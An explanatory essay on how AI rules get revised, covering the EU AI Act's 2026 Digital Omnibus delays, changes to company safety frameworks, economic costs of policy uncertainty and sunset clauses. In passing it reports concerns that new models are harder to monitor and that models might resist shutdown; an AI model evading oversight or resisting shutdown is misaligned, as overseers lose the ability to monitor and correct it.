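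Some would object that a well-written duty hardly needs revising. If a law sets the required outcome and leaves the method to companies, they have to improve their methods as the technology changes. The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes partly works this way. It applies to a system that can foreseeably produce such images unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law's preamble ties that standard to the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028, even if the law doesn't change.

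Outcome-based duties can also cover problems that legislators did not foresee. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission did not have to amend the Act first.

The drawback is that someone still has to decide what counts as adequate. According to an open letter that Uuk summarizes, the most demanding obligations for advanced models rest on companies' own declarations, and the EU should develop the capacity to check them. Companies also want to know in advance what will satisfy a regulator, so they wait for technical standards. An outcome-based duty therefore moves much of the revision into standards and guidance, and may be hard to apply until those exist, as happened with the EU's high-risk duties.

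### The Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act. Most high-risk duties were due to apply six days later. The Omnibus postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

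It also loosened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which products count as high-risk. Other changes made the Act stricter. The ban on sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, and the AI Office gained detailed powers to investigate and fine companies, including daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. We therefore can't tell from the number of revisions whether a law is becoming more protective.

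The Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because the technical standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were late. They said keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs and risked countries interpreting the rules differently. They cited the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption as the reason for the ban.

The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but were concerned about the delay because AI was changing quickly. In a joint opinion in January 2026, they asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency. Digital-rights groups, including the network EDRi, opposed the wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights.

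A temporary delay can also have permanent effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards. The exemption was in the original Act, but the postponement gives companies another 16 months to release products that qualify.

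Legislators also replaced a conditional start date with a fixed one. The Commission had proposed that the duties for uses such as recruitment begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Under the final law, they begin on 2 December 2027. Companies can now plan with more confidence, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are finished early.

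### When companies revise their own rules

AI companies' safety frameworks specify which safeguards each dangerous capability would require. A company can change its framework without waiting for a legislature, so these frameworks have changed more often than laws. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and new versions in February and September 2025. The September version extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and added more on models that might resist being shut down.

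Other revisions have loosened commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle it through other policies. It also said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included announcing the change publicly.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to extend the maximum time between comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had made its teams prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. At the pace METR measured in 2026, though, the length of tasks AI models can complete would roughly triple in six months.

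In May 2025, about a week before it first applied a stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders. In version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back development unilaterally if safeguards were not ready, and added public risk reports every three to six months. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued.

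Such revisions let companies fix commitments they have learned are impractical or badly aimed. But the company also decides when to loosen a rule that only it has to follow, and it can do so just as the rule starts to matter. The timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, since people often discover what is wrong with a requirement when they first have to meet it. The EU's postponement came equally late. SB 53 requires companies to publish their reasons for a change, which makes a convenient change easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

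### What uncertainty costs

Research on other industries suggests that uncertainty about policy reduces investment. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Baker, Bloom and Davis built an index of this uncertainty from newspaper articles. They estimated that when uncertainty rises as much as it did in the United States between 2005–06 and 2011–12, investment then falls by about 6% and employment by 0.35%. These are economy-wide statistical relationships, and another cause may have contributed to both the uncertainty and the falls.

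Companies can hold back investment even when they know the date of a decision in advance. Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, found that companies in many countries invested 4.8% less on average in years with a national election. Most companies know roughly when an election will be, but not who will win. By analogy, a scheduled review of an AI law could lead companies to wait for its outcome before investing, especially if the review could change their main duties. A narrow review of one threshold should cause less delay.

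Reversing a rule may also make later rules less credible. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) studied American states that required electricity suppliers to use more renewable energy. The requirements led to less new investment in states that had passed and repealed a reform of their electricity industry than in other states. The Omnibus could have a similar effect if companies that prepared for August 2026 conclude that they should have waited. These studies measured investment in general, not spending on AI safety, so their percentages can't be used to estimate what the Omnibus cost.

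### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. This forces a decision, whereas a review clause requires only a report. The AI Act contains a weak version, in which the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years but renews automatically unless the Parliament or Council objects at least three months before the term ends.

Sunset clauses that require active renewal take more work. Starting in 1976, about three dozen American states adopted laws under which public agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Kearney's 1990 survey, *Sunset*, found that roughly a third of those states had since repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. This evidence is about agencies, not technical rules, and it doesn't show whether the reviews improved the agencies that survived.

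For AI, an expiry date seems better suited to a threshold or test than to a duty. If a threshold expires, the previous method of classifying models can apply until the regulator sets a new threshold, but if a duty to report incidents expires because legislators are too busy to renew it, the protection disappears.

### Has anyone measured gaming before and after a revision?

The AI Act is too new for a useful before-and-after comparison. Enforcement of its original bans and fines for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and most high-risk duties have never applied. It will take years to build up records as long as those for car emissions and school tests.

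New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish audits of them for bias. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so the researchers could not tell whether the others had broken it, avoided it or had no such tools. The study is an example of a first measurement, but it covers only one version of the law, so it can't show the effect of a revision.

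The EU's computing threshold would allow a cleaner test of whether developers limit their training runs to avoid stricter duties. If they do, an unusual number of models would fall just below 10^25 operations, and that cluster should move if the Commission moves the threshold. Researchers would need reliable figures for training computation before and after the change, including for models below the threshold, whose developers have less reason to disclose this information.
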